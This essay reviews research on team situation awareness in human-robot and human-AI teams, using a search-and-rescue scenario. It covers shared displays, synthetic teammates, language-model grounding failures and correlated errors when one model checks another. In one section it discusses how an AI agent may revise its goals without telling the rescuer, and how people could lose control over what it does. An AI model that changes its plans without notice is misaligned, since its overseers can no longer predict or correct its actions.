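The benefit of the job descriptions is also hard to interpret, because the teams that read them could make a plan together as well. They may have done better because each player understood the other's job, or because they had agreed on what to do. An agreement made face to face is common knowledge, so in the second case the players would have been acting on more than their separate mental models.

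In five of the six highest-scoring teams, the intelligence officer largely ignored the commander's requests and identified every aircraft as soon as it appeared. This extreme form of anticipating a partner's needs worked because there were never more than six aircraft on the screen. It also left one player with a lot of work and the other with very little. Bolstad and Endsley warn that more aircraft would have overwhelmed the officer.

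### A full copy or an extract

Seeing a partner's screen may help because it contains a few useful facts, and slow people down because of everything else on it. If so, a display of only the useful facts should work better. Bolstad and Endsley (1999), in *The Effects of Task Load and Shared Displays on Team Situation Awareness*, tested this with 18 teams playing a harder version of the same game. Six teams could not see the partner's screen, six could see all of it, and six had an "abstracted display", a small panel on their own screen.

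They chose what went into the panel by working out which of the partner's information each job needed. The intelligence officer's panel listed the aircraft in order of their distance from the base and showed how reliable each sensor currently was. The commander's panel showed the sensor reports behind each identification, so the commander could see whether the sensors had agreed. All the teams could talk while they played.

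The researchers varied the workload by limiting the number of aircraft on the screen to three, six or nine. With three, the type of display made no significant difference. With six or nine, teams with the panel had the fewest penalty points, and teams with the full view had the most. Reward points for full-view teams also levelled off between six and nine aircraft, while those of the other teams kept rising.

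The panel was clearly better than the full view, but its advantage over no sharing is less certain. Across all workloads, teams with the panel earned about as many reward points as teams without a shared display, and their penalty score was lower, but not significantly. With only six teams per display, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The statistical tests also treated 162 rounds as independent observations, although they came from only 18 teams, so the differences that did reach significance are less certain than they appear.

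The two displays differed in position as well as content. The panel was on the player's own screen, but the player had to look across at another monitor to use the full view. Some of the panel's advantage may have come from its position. Showing the full view in a window on the player's own screen would have made a fairer comparison.

The 1999 results also seem to conflict with those from 1998, when teams that could see their partner's whole screen collected fewer penalty points than teams that started behind the barrier. In 1999, Bolstad and Endsley encouraged all teams to talk during play and find out what the other player was doing, so players probably had less to learn from the full view. The researchers also never removed the displays, so the follow-up can't show whether either display would have had a lasting benefit.

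The number of requests teammates make is a poor guide to how well they are coordinating. The teams with the full view had the worst scores, although they appeared to work together most closely. More than half of the aircraft their intelligence officers identified were ones the commander had asked for, compared with fewer than a fifth in the other two groups. The researchers suggest that players with the panel had less reason to ask for information because they could read it there. Teams with no shared display also made few requests, perhaps because they never learned what their partners could provide.

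### Showing who has taken which job

All of these displays showed aircraft, places or sensor reports. People who divide work among themselves also need to know what their partners have decided to do. In *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey studied this with teams of three who controlled simulated search-and-rescue vehicles. New contacts kept appearing on a map all three could see. Someone had to send a scouting vehicle to identify each contact, and then a second vehicle to deliver aid or remove a threat.

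In the first experiment, ten teams tried two ways of dividing the work. Each person either controlled a single type of vehicle or had one vehicle of every type and could do any job. The flexible arrangement was slower overall, partly because people sent vehicles to contacts that someone else was already dealing with about 17 times per mission, compared with about 10 when roles were fixed. In one exchange, two operators announced that they were taking the same contact, and the third had to tell one of them to go elsewhere. In another team, everyone could see an unclaimed contact but not whether it was anyone's job, and it went unhandled while one operator had no vehicles at work.

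The second experiment kept the flexible arrangement and tested two display aids with 24 new teams. One aid shrank a contact and turned it white as soon as someone had assigned a vehicle to it. The other listed the contacts that nobody had claimed. Each team worked with each aid alone, with both, and with neither.

| Aid | Average time to deal with a contact | Chat messages per mission |
|---|---|---|
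| None | 292 seconds | 13.8 |
| White icons | 277 seconds | 5.8 |
| List of unclaimed contacts | 262 seconds | 5.2 |
| Both | 242 seconds | 5.0 |

With both aids, teams dealt with contacts 17% faster than with neither. They also sent fewer than half as many messages, mainly because people no longer had to report what they were doing. They rated their own workload slightly lower, at 45.9 out of 100 compared with 49.8.

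The two aids contained almost the same information but helped in different ways. The white icons greatly reduced how often two people went for the same contact, while the list alone had little effect on this. The list was better for spotting contacts that everyone had forgotten, and teams with only the list were faster than teams with only the icons. But the list covered part of the map, and people hid it about a fifth of the time.

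The experiments gave opposite results on whether talking helps a team. In the first, contacts waited less time for a vehicle in teams that sent more messages. In the second, the teams with the most help sent the fewest messages and were the fastest. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the aids being another channel for the same information. A quiet team may have no need to talk if the map shows who has claimed what, but is probably short of information if it doesn't.

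A contact that turns white on every screen also comes close to creating common knowledge, if everyone knows how the display works. The person who claimed the contact knows that the others can see the claim, and the others know that this person expects them to leave it alone. The experiment doesn't show how much this common knowledge helped, because an operator who merely noticed the white icon would also have left the contact alone.

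### How much to share

When people are busy, the evidence favours sharing an extract of a partner's information rather than all of it. The extract should include whatever affects one's own decisions and show which jobs other people have taken. On the hillside, each rescuer's tablet could show the other's location, the areas they have claimed and any request for help. For a job like the ledge, each tablet should also show that both rescuers have accepted, and a short radio call would help in case one of them isn't looking at the screen.

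When the workload is light, people can probably manage with any of these displays, or just by talking. In Bolstad and Endsley's game, three aircraft counted as a light load and six were enough for the full view to do harm, but those numbers are specific to that game. A rescue team would have to find its own limit by trying the display during a busy exercise, because good and bad designs might work equally well in a quiet one.

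A full view of a partner's screen may still be useful in training. The 1998 teams that started with it later did well without it, so an hour beside the drone's operator might teach a rescuer what the operator needs to hear and when. The rescuer could then use a much simpler map on the hillside.

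## What changes when one of the teammates is a machine

A rescuer who decides to skip the quarry will probably tell his partner, because he knows she is counting on him to search it. The drone's software will report a change of plan only if its designers programmed it to, and it has no information about what she is counting on unless someone enters it or a sensor picks it up.

A mixed team therefore needs awareness in two directions. People need to know the machine's task, its state and what it will do next. The machine needs to know what the people are doing, what they have already found out and what they intend. (A machine's "awareness" here means only the information that its software holds and uses to choose its actions.)

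### How each direction fails

Suppose the software has assigned the quarry to the drone, but the battery runs low and the drone flies back to base camp. Every marker on the searcher's tablet is correct, but the tablet shows where the drone has been, not what it will do next. She assumes the drone will search the quarry and goes to the wood, so nobody searches the quarry.

Now suppose the battery is full and she can see the drone's planned route. She walks through the wood and finds it empty, but the map gives her no way to record a search on foot. The software sends the drone to the nearest ground listed as unsearched, so the drone spends its flying time over the wood and never reaches the quarry. A better display would have prevented the mistake about the battery, but she needed a button for marking the wood as searched to prevent the wasted flight.

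Australia's national science agency interviewed people who regularly work with robots, in jobs ranging from disaster response to surgery. CSIRO's *Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human-Robot Teams* (2025) lists five gaps between the awareness that people need and the awareness they have. On the hillside, they might look like this:

| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Latency | She learns that the drone has left the quarry ten minutes after it went |
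| Loss | She knew that the battery was low but has forgotten |
| Inaccuracy | She thinks the drone is searching the quarry when it is only passing over |
| Incompleteness | She knows where the drone is but not where it is going |
| Excess | Her tablet reports every change in the drone's height and speed |

CSIRO's *Our Dynamic Situational Awareness Framework* (2025) rejects the common assumption that a person working with robots should know everything at all times.

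Knowing about the robot is also different from knowing about the surroundings, and a person absorbed in one may lose track of the other. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) describes an experiment that measures the two separately. A robot explores and finds places where someone needs help, and a participant walks to each place and completes a task there, but the robot doesn't wait for them to finish. The experimenters pause the exercise and ask the participant about both the robot and the surroundings.

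### A software pilot in a drone crew

A project that ran from 2011 to 2016 examined whether a machine can be a full member of a crew. In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) describe a three-member crew that flies a simulated drone and photographs targets in 40-minute missions. For each target, the navigator tells the pilot what is coming up, the pilot and the photographer negotiate a suitable height and speed, and the photographer tells the others whether the picture is good. They communicate by text chat.

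The experiment had three conditions. In the control condition, all three team members were novices. In the expert condition, two novices worked with a person skilled at piloting the simulated drone. In the synthetic condition, two novices worked with a software pilot from the US Air Force's research laboratory. Its developers built it on ACT-R, a computer model of human memory, vision and other mental processes, and gave it about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words.

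The program could do the pilot's job. In 120 test runs with simple software partners, it scored 889, while human pilots averaged 767. (The human pilots had human partners, who were probably less predictable, so the comparison favors the program.) Even so, Cooke and colleagues predicted that it would do better alone than as a team player and would give and request information at the wrong times.

The researchers measured the results of each mission and the timing of messages between crew members. To measure team situation awareness, they used "roadblocks", unexpected events that the crew had to overcome. *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) defines awareness in these experiments as getting the right information from the right person in time to deal with the event. This differs from freezing a simulation and asking questions, because the crew's score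 depends on what its members do rather than what they could tell an experimenter.

According to *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of the field, crews with the software pilot performed as well as the all-novice crews, and both did worse than crews with the expert. But the crews with the software pilot volunteered less information. Researchers call volunteering information "pushing" and asking for it "pulling". Effective crews push more than they pull because their members anticipate what others need, for example by sending the photographer the height for the next target before the photographer asks.

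This result covers whole crews, so we can't tell from it how much of the silence came from the program. People may also have volunteered less information to a program than they would have to a person.

Poor anticipation does the most harm when something unexpected happens, so an average mission score can hide its effects. *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry* cites findings that crews with an artificial member communicated more rigidly, which made them worse at overcoming unexpected barriers. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review, likewise reports that mixed crews scored lower on coordinated awareness, and attributes this to the software's lack of anticipation.

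The program belongs to an earlier generation of AI. The researchers moved their crews from voice to text partly because the program handled text better. Current systems use language far better, but a fluent program can still fail to identify what its partner needs to hear.

### When adding software doubled the score

The NeoCITIES experiment seems to point the other way. Teams of three managed emergencies in a simulated city (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021, *Who/What is My Teammate?*). One player sent out hazardous-materials vehicles, another sent police, and the third sent fire and ambulance crews. A tanker collision, for example, needed a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck. Teams scored points for sending the right vehicles quickly.

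The researchers recruited 60 people online and compared four kinds of team, with ten teams of each kind. After five rounds of five minutes, the human players rated how well their team members understood their work and each other.

| Team | Team score | Average rating of shared understanding (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | Lowest | 74.8 |
| Two people, one program | About double the all-human score | 43.8 |
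| One person, two programs | Almost the same as with one program | 43.0 |
| Three programs | Highest, with mixed teams about 17% lower | – |

All-human teams also had the lowest scores for team awareness, while the other three kinds did not differ significantly. But the software calculated these scores from whether the right vehicles arrived in the right order and close together, without asking the players what they knew. The awareness score is therefore nearly a second measure of performance, as McNeese and colleagues partly acknowledge.

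I think the result mostly shows that the task suited software. The program had trained on 200,000 runs of the same simulation, while its human partners had a training page and 25 minutes of play, during which their teams did not improve significantly. The game gave the program the position of every event and vehicle as a grid of numbers, and vehicles finished their work as soon as they arrived, so there was little to interpret or negotiate.

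The researchers made the ten all-software teams by training one model to play all three roles and running it ten times. Each team was closer to one player with nine vehicles than to three players who must work out what the others will do.

Replacing one person with a program doubled the score, but replacing a second person made almost no difference. If the program helped only by being faster than a person, a second program should have helped too. McNeese and colleagues suggest that people followed the program's lead. It couldn't chat, but its partners could see on the map and the event cards where its vehicles were going and which had arrived. If so, the shared display gave people some of the information they would otherwise have got through conversation, much as the white icons did in Gao, Cummings and Solovey's experiment.

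However, the single program always played the hazardous-materials role. The researchers say the roles carried equal responsibility, but if people found that role hardest, giving it to a program would have removed the main bottleneck. Teams with a well-practised person in the same role would have been a useful comparison.

### Why feeling understood did not predict the score

Players rated shared understanding about 42% lower in mixed teams than in all-human teams. (The paper's abstract says 58% lower, but the mixed teams' ratings were roughly 58% of the all-human teams' ratings.) Part of this difference comes from the questions, which asked, for instance, whether teammates listened well and tried to express their opinions. A program that couldn't chat had no way to do either.

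*Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition* found that merely believing a teammate was artificial affected how much shared understanding people perceived. This belief had no significant effect on how similar their mental models were.

McNeese and colleagues conclude that perceived understanding did not predict performance. In their analysis, higher ratings of understanding went with lower scores. But the analysis pooled all the teams that included people, and the all-human teams had both the highest ratings and the lowest scores. That alone would produce a negative relationship, even if, among the all-human teams, those that felt they understood each other best also scored best. The ratings accounted for about 94% of the variation in scores, probably because they largely reflected which kind of team a player was in.

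So we shouldn't compare a mixed team with a human one by asking which feels more like a team. The experiment can't show whether better understanding would help a given mixed team, but there is some evidence that it would. *Let's Think Together!*, another study with the same simulation, found that explicitly shared goals and messages about actions particularly helped teams that included AI.

People also have more of an advantage on other tasks. In *Teaming Up with Artificial Agents*, which used non-routine analytical problems, all-human teams completed every task more often than mixed teams, although they were slower and made more errors. A rescue involves both kinds of work. Software may be better at sending the nearest vehicle to each of thirty incidents, but it can't necessarily work out why a walker left the path.

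### Estimating what a person knows

The programs in these experiments had little or no information about what their partners had noticed. If the drone's software could estimate what a rescuer had noticed, it could alert her only when she had overlooked a marker. It might base the estimate on what her tablet had displayed, whether she had opened the marker and whether she had then changed direction, although none of these proves that she understood what she saw.

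Arsha Ali, Lionel Robert and Dawn Tilbury of the University of Michigan worked on estimating situation awareness in human-robot teams from 2022 to mid-2025. The Automotive Research Center's *Estimating and Calibrating Situation Awareness for Improving Human-Robot Teaming Performance* says they started with a search task involving one or two people and up to five ground robots. They treat awareness as a quantity that rises as information arrives, fades over time and can drop suddenly when the surroundings change. They also suppose that each person has a desired level of awareness, which depends on the context. The robots' messages should bring people to that level without overloading them.

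The project summary gives no accuracy figures, and a single figure could be misleading. Suppose a rescuer overlooks 10 of every 100 markers, and the software is right 80% of the time about whether she has noticed a marker. It would alert her to 8 of the 10 she overlooked, but also to 18 of the 90 she had already seen. Software that classified every marker as noticed would be right 90% of the time but would never alert her.

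Whether the estimates are worth having depends on what each error costs. If an alert takes a minute of her time and an overlooked marker delays the rescue by 30 minutes, the three possible policies cost the following:

| Policy | Alerts per 100 markers | Markers still overlooked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 0 | 10 | 300 minutes |
| Alert when the software judges that she has not noticed | 26 | 2 | 86 minutes |
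| Always alert | 100 | 0 | 100 minutes |

Using the estimates saves 14 minutes compared with alerting her every time. But if each overlooked marker wasted an hour, the total with the estimates would be 146 minutes, and alerting her every time would be better. The two approaches break even when each overlooked marker wastes 37 minutes. These numbers are all invented, and they assume that she reads every alert, which becomes less likely as alerts multiply. A machine that acts on its estimate of what people know is therefore most useful when interruptions waste a lot of time and a missed message is not a disaster.

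### Language models that skip the checks

Large language models can chat, unlike the program in NeoCITIES. But besides passing on information, people in conversation acknowledge what they have heard, ask what the speaker meant and repeat instructions back. Researchers call these "grounding acts" because people use them to establish common ground.

Suppose a rescuer tells a human drone pilot to "fly the wood again" when there are two woods on the hillside. The pilot will probably ask which one she means. A language-model agent might choose one and reply only that the drone is on its way. The reply sounds like confirmation, but it doesn't create common knowledge of where the drone is going.

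Shaikh and colleagues (2024) tested how often language models perform such checks by having them generate turns in conversations from existing datasets. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models produced fewer grounding acts than people did and seemed to assume common ground. Writing the next turn of a recorded conversation is rather different from working with someone on a live task, and models from 2024 are now old.

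However, Lindley and colleagues cite later work by Dombi and colleagues (2025) and Poelitz and colleagues (2026) as evidence that models can fail to ask clarifying questions and are inconsistent about revealing their assumptions. Models may also resolve an ambiguous phrase without detecting that the user has a different task in mind. For example, an agent might correctly work out that she means the east wood, but send the drone to look for people when she wants it to check whether the path is passable.

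People don't reliably supply what the machine is missing. Lindley and colleagues also cite Sharma and colleagues (2026), who found that people give models infrequent, low-quality feedback.

An agent can perform these checks if people set it up to. Lindley and colleagues observed a scientific team whose agent asked structured questions, one at a time, before the team settled its plan. Three team members gave three different answers to one question, which revealed a disagreement among the people as well as helping the agent.

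### When an agent revises its goals

A team that has confirmed its shared understanding may soon lose it. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that theories of team awareness assume a fairly stable teammate, so members' views should converge if they keep comparing what they know and correcting each other. But an AI agent that can revise its own plans and goals may depart from what the team agreed, even while everyone still agrees on the facts.

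Suppose a rescuer and an agent directing a drone both know that two walkers are missing and that the quarry is unsearched, and both expect the drone to go there next. Then the wind rises, and the agent gives more weight to saving the battery, so it keeps the drone near base camp. The rescuer still knows what is on the hillside and what it means, but her projection that the drone will search the quarry next is now wrong. The two lack what Lou and colleagues call "projection congruence", which means that people and AI expect similar futures and give similar weight to competing goals.

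Human teammates change their minds too, so awareness has always needed updating. According to Lou and colleagues, though, shared norms and accountability constrain people, who also negotiate changes through social cues. An AI agent may give only a subtle sign of a new plan, or none.

Their argument seems stronger for mental models. A rescuer who has worked with the same human partner for years can rely on what she has learned about him. An AI agent may behave differently from one mission to the next because of a software update, new instructions, extra tools or stored memories. Her mental model of the agent may then be out of date, and more practice with the old version could make her more confident in the wrong prediction.

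Lou and colleagues also warn that repeated updating could widen a disagreement, and that people could share an agent's awareness while losing control over what it does. These arguments are conceptual, and the paper reports no experiment that tests them. How much these risks matter will depend on the agent's design. An agent that must ask before changing its goals would cause fewer surprises than one that can reweigh them without notice, but it would interrupt people more.

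### When stored notes outlive their meaning

Teams that work with language-model agents often keep goals, plans and meeting records in a store that both people and agents can read. This should help agents stay up to date, but Lindley and colleagues argue that stored context can remain while its meaning for the work changes.

At noon, the rescuers write "search the quarry first" in their shared notes because they believe the walkers parked nearby. At two o'clock someone finds the walkers' car on the other side of the hill, and the rescuers agree by radio to move the search. Nobody edits the note, so the agent reads it and sends the drone to the quarry.

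A time label helps less here than it does with an old marker, because the description of the walkers also dates from noon and is still correct. The agent needs to know that the team has replaced the instruction. Lindley and colleagues call this kind of status a "coordination property". Examples include whether a goal is current and whether anyone has verified a piece of evidence. The status may differ between members, since one may consider the evidence good enough while another does not.

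Their account is based on three cases from 2026. In the scientific team, members reached agreement while working through an agent's questions together, but much of their reasoning never entered the files the agent used. In a machine-learning research team, members' understanding diverged between meetings, and agents increased the amount of work that no single person fully understood. The third case was the researchers' own shared store, which held 186 meeting transcripts. Their agents consulted the written goals first, but the team often changed its thinking in meetings without updating them.

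Lindley and colleagues describe their cases as illustrative and say they have not yet tested the framework they built from them. Two cases draw on outside teams, with four and seven participants, and the third draws on the researchers' reflections on their own work. The cases make the problem believable but don't show how common it is. Lindley and colleagues also cite Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), who found that giving agents context files raised computing costs and did not generally make the agents more successful. This finding casts doubt on simply storing more information, but it doesn't show that outdated notes were why the files didn't help. A direct test would give two groups of teams the same notes, mark the superseded ones for only one group, and count how often the agents in each group acted on an abandoned plan.

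## How a shared source turns single errors into team errors

On the hillside, the drone's software misses 10% of the walkers who are present, and so does each rescuer who searches without the map. The number of walkers that the software and a rescuer both miss depends on how often they miss the same ones. Two observers make correlated errors when they err on the same cases more often than chance would produce, and sharing a map tends to cause such errors.

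### The chance that both miss

If the two observers have miss rates m₁ and m₂ and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss a given walker is m₁m₂. When both rates are 10%, that chance is 1%.

To allow for correlation, give each observer a 1 for a miss and a 0 for a find. The covariance of these two scores is the actual chance that both miss, minus m₁m₂. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and a score that equals 1 with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). Rearranging gives:

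P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

When both miss rates are 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The last column of the table is for the wood that had an even chance of containing a walker before the flight. The drone has marked nobody there, and now the rescuer reports nobody either.

| The rescuer's errors | ρ | Both miss | Chance that the wood still holds a walker |
|---|---|---|---|
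| Independent of the software's | 0 | 1% | 1.0% |
| Partly the same | 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Identical, because she looks only at the map | 1 | 10% | 9.1% |

The chance was already 9.1% before she reported, so in the last row her report adds no information. Base camp may not realize this, because it now has two reports that the wood is empty.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, imagine that one observer copies the other with some probability and otherwise answers independently. If both are equally accurate, that probability equals the correlation. In the middle row, the correlation is 0.5, so the rescuer can be pictured as going by the map half the time and looking for herself the other half. Both miss 10% when she goes by the map and 1% when she looks for herself, which averages to 5.5%.

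Errors can also be correlated when neither teammate copies the other. Suppose 20 of the hundred walkers are lying under thick trees, where the drone and the rescuer each miss half of the people at random, and neither misses anyone in the open. Each still misses 10 people, and 5 of those are the same for both, which is a correlation of 0.44. Taking away the rescuer's tablet would stop her copying the drone, but both would still miss people under the trees. A search dog might help there, because it doesn't need to see the walker.

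### What extra observers are worth

Suppose n observers each estimate a walker's position with the same variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. If the errors were independent, it would be σ²/n. The effective number of independent observers is the number that would give the same variance:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five observers correlated at 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.7. Ten are worth 1.8, and however many more join, they are never worth more than 1/ρ, which is 2. (Double counting is the extreme case: ρ is 1, and ten copies of one sighting are worth one sighting.)

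This formula applies to averages, but the chance that everyone misses a walker also depends on why the errors are correlated. If all five observers use the same map half the time and search independently the rest of the time, they all miss 5.0% of walkers, hardly better than the 5.5% for two observers. With the thick trees, the correlation is nearly as high, but all five miss only 0.6% of walkers, because each new searcher has another chance to find someone in the undergrowth. Sending more people is therefore reasonable when the wood is hard to search, but it helps little when they all rely on the same bad map.

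### Measuring whether two observers err together

Accuracy can't show whether two observers make the same mistakes, so researchers compare their answers case by case. They usually measure error consistency. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) adapted this measure from Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between people rating the same things.

Suppose the software and the rescuer separately examine 200 photographs, each with one walker in it:

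| | Software finds the walker | Software misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rescuer finds the walker** | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| **Rescuer misses** | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| **Total** | 180 | 20 | 200 |

They are both right or both wrong on 182 photographs, so the observed agreement is 0.91. Two independent observers with 90% accuracy would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of them. Error consistency, κ, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

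κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

A κ of 0 means the errors are independent, and a κ of 1 means they fall on exactly the same cases. When the two observers are equally accurate, κ equals the ρ in the formula for joint misses.

κ can mislead when the two teammates' error rates differ. Suppose the software misses 10% of walkers and a tired rescuer misses 40%, including everyone the software misses. Then κ is only 0.29, which looks fairly reassuring, even though the rescuer would never find a walker the software had missed. A better measure for choosing a person to check a machine is the share of the machine's misses that the person catches, which is 9 of 20 in the table.

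Estimates of error consistency are also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the differences between people and machines that earlier studies reported.

### People and vision models often miss different things

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to ten people and a set of image-recognition networks. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. In the largest test, each of the 1,280 images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The third column below illustrates what each κ would mean for two observers who each missed 10% of walkers, which the experiment did not measure.

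| Pair | κ | Both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person and ResNet-50, a standard network | 0.068 | 1.6% |
| Two people | 0.331 | 4.0% |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system | 0.711 | 7.4% |

So the two networks, which have quite different designs, made nearly the same mistakes, while a person and a network were almost independent.

Those networks are now old, but the gap between people and machines has lasted. Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to a later, larger comparison and found that the gap was probably real, though many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant. In *LAION-C* (2025), a test of models trained on huge collections of web images, the models' error consistency with people ranged from 0 to 0.4. The best models matched or beat people on badly distorted images, but their errors had not become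 more like human errors.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) tried to make comparisons of human and machine errors fairer by grouping distortions according to how difficult people found them. Models that learn from images and text together were the most consistently similar to people, but no model's errors matched people's as closely as people's errors matched each other's.

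A rescuer scanning the ground and a detector processing the drone's camera images probably make fairly independent errors at first, perhaps more independent than those of two people. The team loses that advantage if the rescuer looks at the detector's output on the tablet first and treats it as an answer. But naming a distorted object in the middle of a picture is a different task from finding somebody on a hillside, and a walker covered by branches is hard for both the rescuer and the detector to spot. Testing both on photographs of half-hidden people would better show how independent their errors are.

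### Using one language model to check another

A team without a spare person to check a machine might use a second machine. For example, a base camp could have one language model summarise the radio reports and another check the summary for mistakes. How well this works depends on whether the second model makes the same mistakes as the first.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and the answers 349 models gave to 12,032 questions on another. They counted how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer, which error consistency doesn't measure. This happened 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the second it was 42%, compared with 13%.

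Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would presumably choose the same ones too. But the reason the answers match makes no difference to a team that relies on the check. Suppose the second model raises an alarm whenever it disagrees with the first, and both are wrong on 10 questions. If each chose at random from three wrong answers, about 7 of the 10 errors would raise an alarm. If they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, only 4 would.

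A better model doesn't necessarily solve this. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after accounting for which company made them. Choosing a second model from a different company doesn't help much either. When both models were wrong, pairs from the same company agreed more often than other pairs, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The models in this study are at least a year old. If the pattern has continued, current models will be more accurate and their remaining errors more alike, but that needs testing.

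Kim and colleagues also had individual models grade the other models' answers. Each judge scored weaker models too high because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It scored stronger models too low because it couldn't recognise right answers to questions it had got wrong.

A disagreement between two models is still worth investigating. Agreement is harder to interpret unless you know how often the two are wrong together, so Kim and colleagues recommend testing each pair of judge and model on questions with known answers.

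### When a person and a machine beat the better of the two

A machine can improve a person's results fairly easily. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that if the machine is more accurate, the person can do better by always following its advice, which makes it unclear why the person is there. A harder test is whether the two together outperform whichever is better alone.

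Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how accurate a pair can be when software combines their answers in the best possible way. Let d_H and d_M be the sensitivities of the human and the machine, meaning how far each one's score for the right label stands above its scores for the wrong labels, in units of the random scatter. Let ρ be the correlation between the two sets of scores. (This is a correlation of underlying scores, so it isn't interchangeable with error consistency.) In a simplified notation, the sensitivity d of the pair is:

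d² = (d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ d_H d_M) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the machine is the better of the two. Subtracting d_M² from both sides shows how much the person adds:

d² − d_M² = (d_H − ρ d_M)² / (1 − ρ²)

The right-hand side can't be negative, so an ideal combination is never worse than the better member. It is no better when d_H/d_M equals ρ. In practice, the person's opinion helps if that ratio is greater than ρ. (Below ρ there is still a gain in theory, but only if the software treats the person's opinion as a clue to the machine's error and counts it the opposite way, which few teams could do reliably.)

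For example, if the machine's sensitivity is 2.0 and the person's is 1.6, the ratio is 0.8. With a correlation of 0.4, the pair reaches 2.18. With a correlation of 0.8, the pair stays at 2.0, so the person adds nothing. A much weaker partner whose errors are different enough can therefore be useful when a nearly equal partner with similar errors might not be.

Steyvers and colleagues set a stricter test, in which a person paired with a machine had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. They collected 28,997 answers from 145 people about 4,800 distorted images, and had five networks classify the same images. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. The mixed pairs often beat both other kinds of pair, but only if the person and the network were about equally accurate.

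On the most distorted images, mixed pairs were right 74.8% of the time when the software used both members' confidence and corrected for their typical mistakes, compared with 63.6% when it had only their answers. A marker without a confidence value leaves out some of the information that makes a second opinion useful.

In that experiment, the people never saw the networks' answers, and software did the combining. In real teams, a person usually sees the machine's answer and then decides, and the results are worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by a Hedges' g (the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation) of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combining them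 brought gains when the people were better than the AI, and losses when the AI was better.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI alone, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. They found much the same pattern:

| Human and AI together, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
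| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The second row of the new analysis uses only 54 experiments, because most researchers didn't test the AI by itself. Leaving out the eight with unusual results shrinks the loss from −0.35 to −0.20. The results also vary so much between experiments that the average poorly predicts any one team's result. Picking the better performer after seeing the scores slightly favours whoever got lucky.

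AI agents carried out nearly every step of the update, from screening papers to extracting the numbers. A model from a different company rechecked samples of 30 papers and agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full texts. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families may still make similar errors, a fair concern given what Kim and colleagues found.

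An ideal combination can't do worse than its better member, so the average loss must come largely from how people and machines actually combine their work. People may reject good advice or accept bad advice, and accepting too much is part of automation bias. When people are better at the task, they may also be better at noticing the machine's errors, which would explain the gains in 2024. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the task between human and AI did better than others. This is only an association, but it makes sense, since a person with a separate job can't copy the machine's answer to it.

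### Why people lean on what everyone can see

The rescuer erred by looking at the map instead of the hillside, but even people who use both and reason perfectly may give the map more weight than its accuracy deserves. Morris and Shin showed this in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), using a model inspired by financial markets, where traders can profit by guessing what other traders will do.

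Picture a large search party spread along a mountain path. Everyone sees the same marker y on the shared map, and each searcher i also has a private clue xᵢ, such as a footprint. Let α be the precision of the marker and β the precision of each private clue, where precision is one divided by the error variance. Each searcher wants to be near the walker and also near the other searchers. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the weight on being near the others. If everyone chooses their best position given what the others will do, searcher i goes to:

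aᵢ = (αy + (1 − r)βxᵢ) / (α + (1 − r)β)

If r were 0, each source would get weight in proportion to its precision. As r increases, the private clue gets less weight. When the marker and the clue are equally precise, the marker's weight is one half at r = 0 and two thirds at r = ½.

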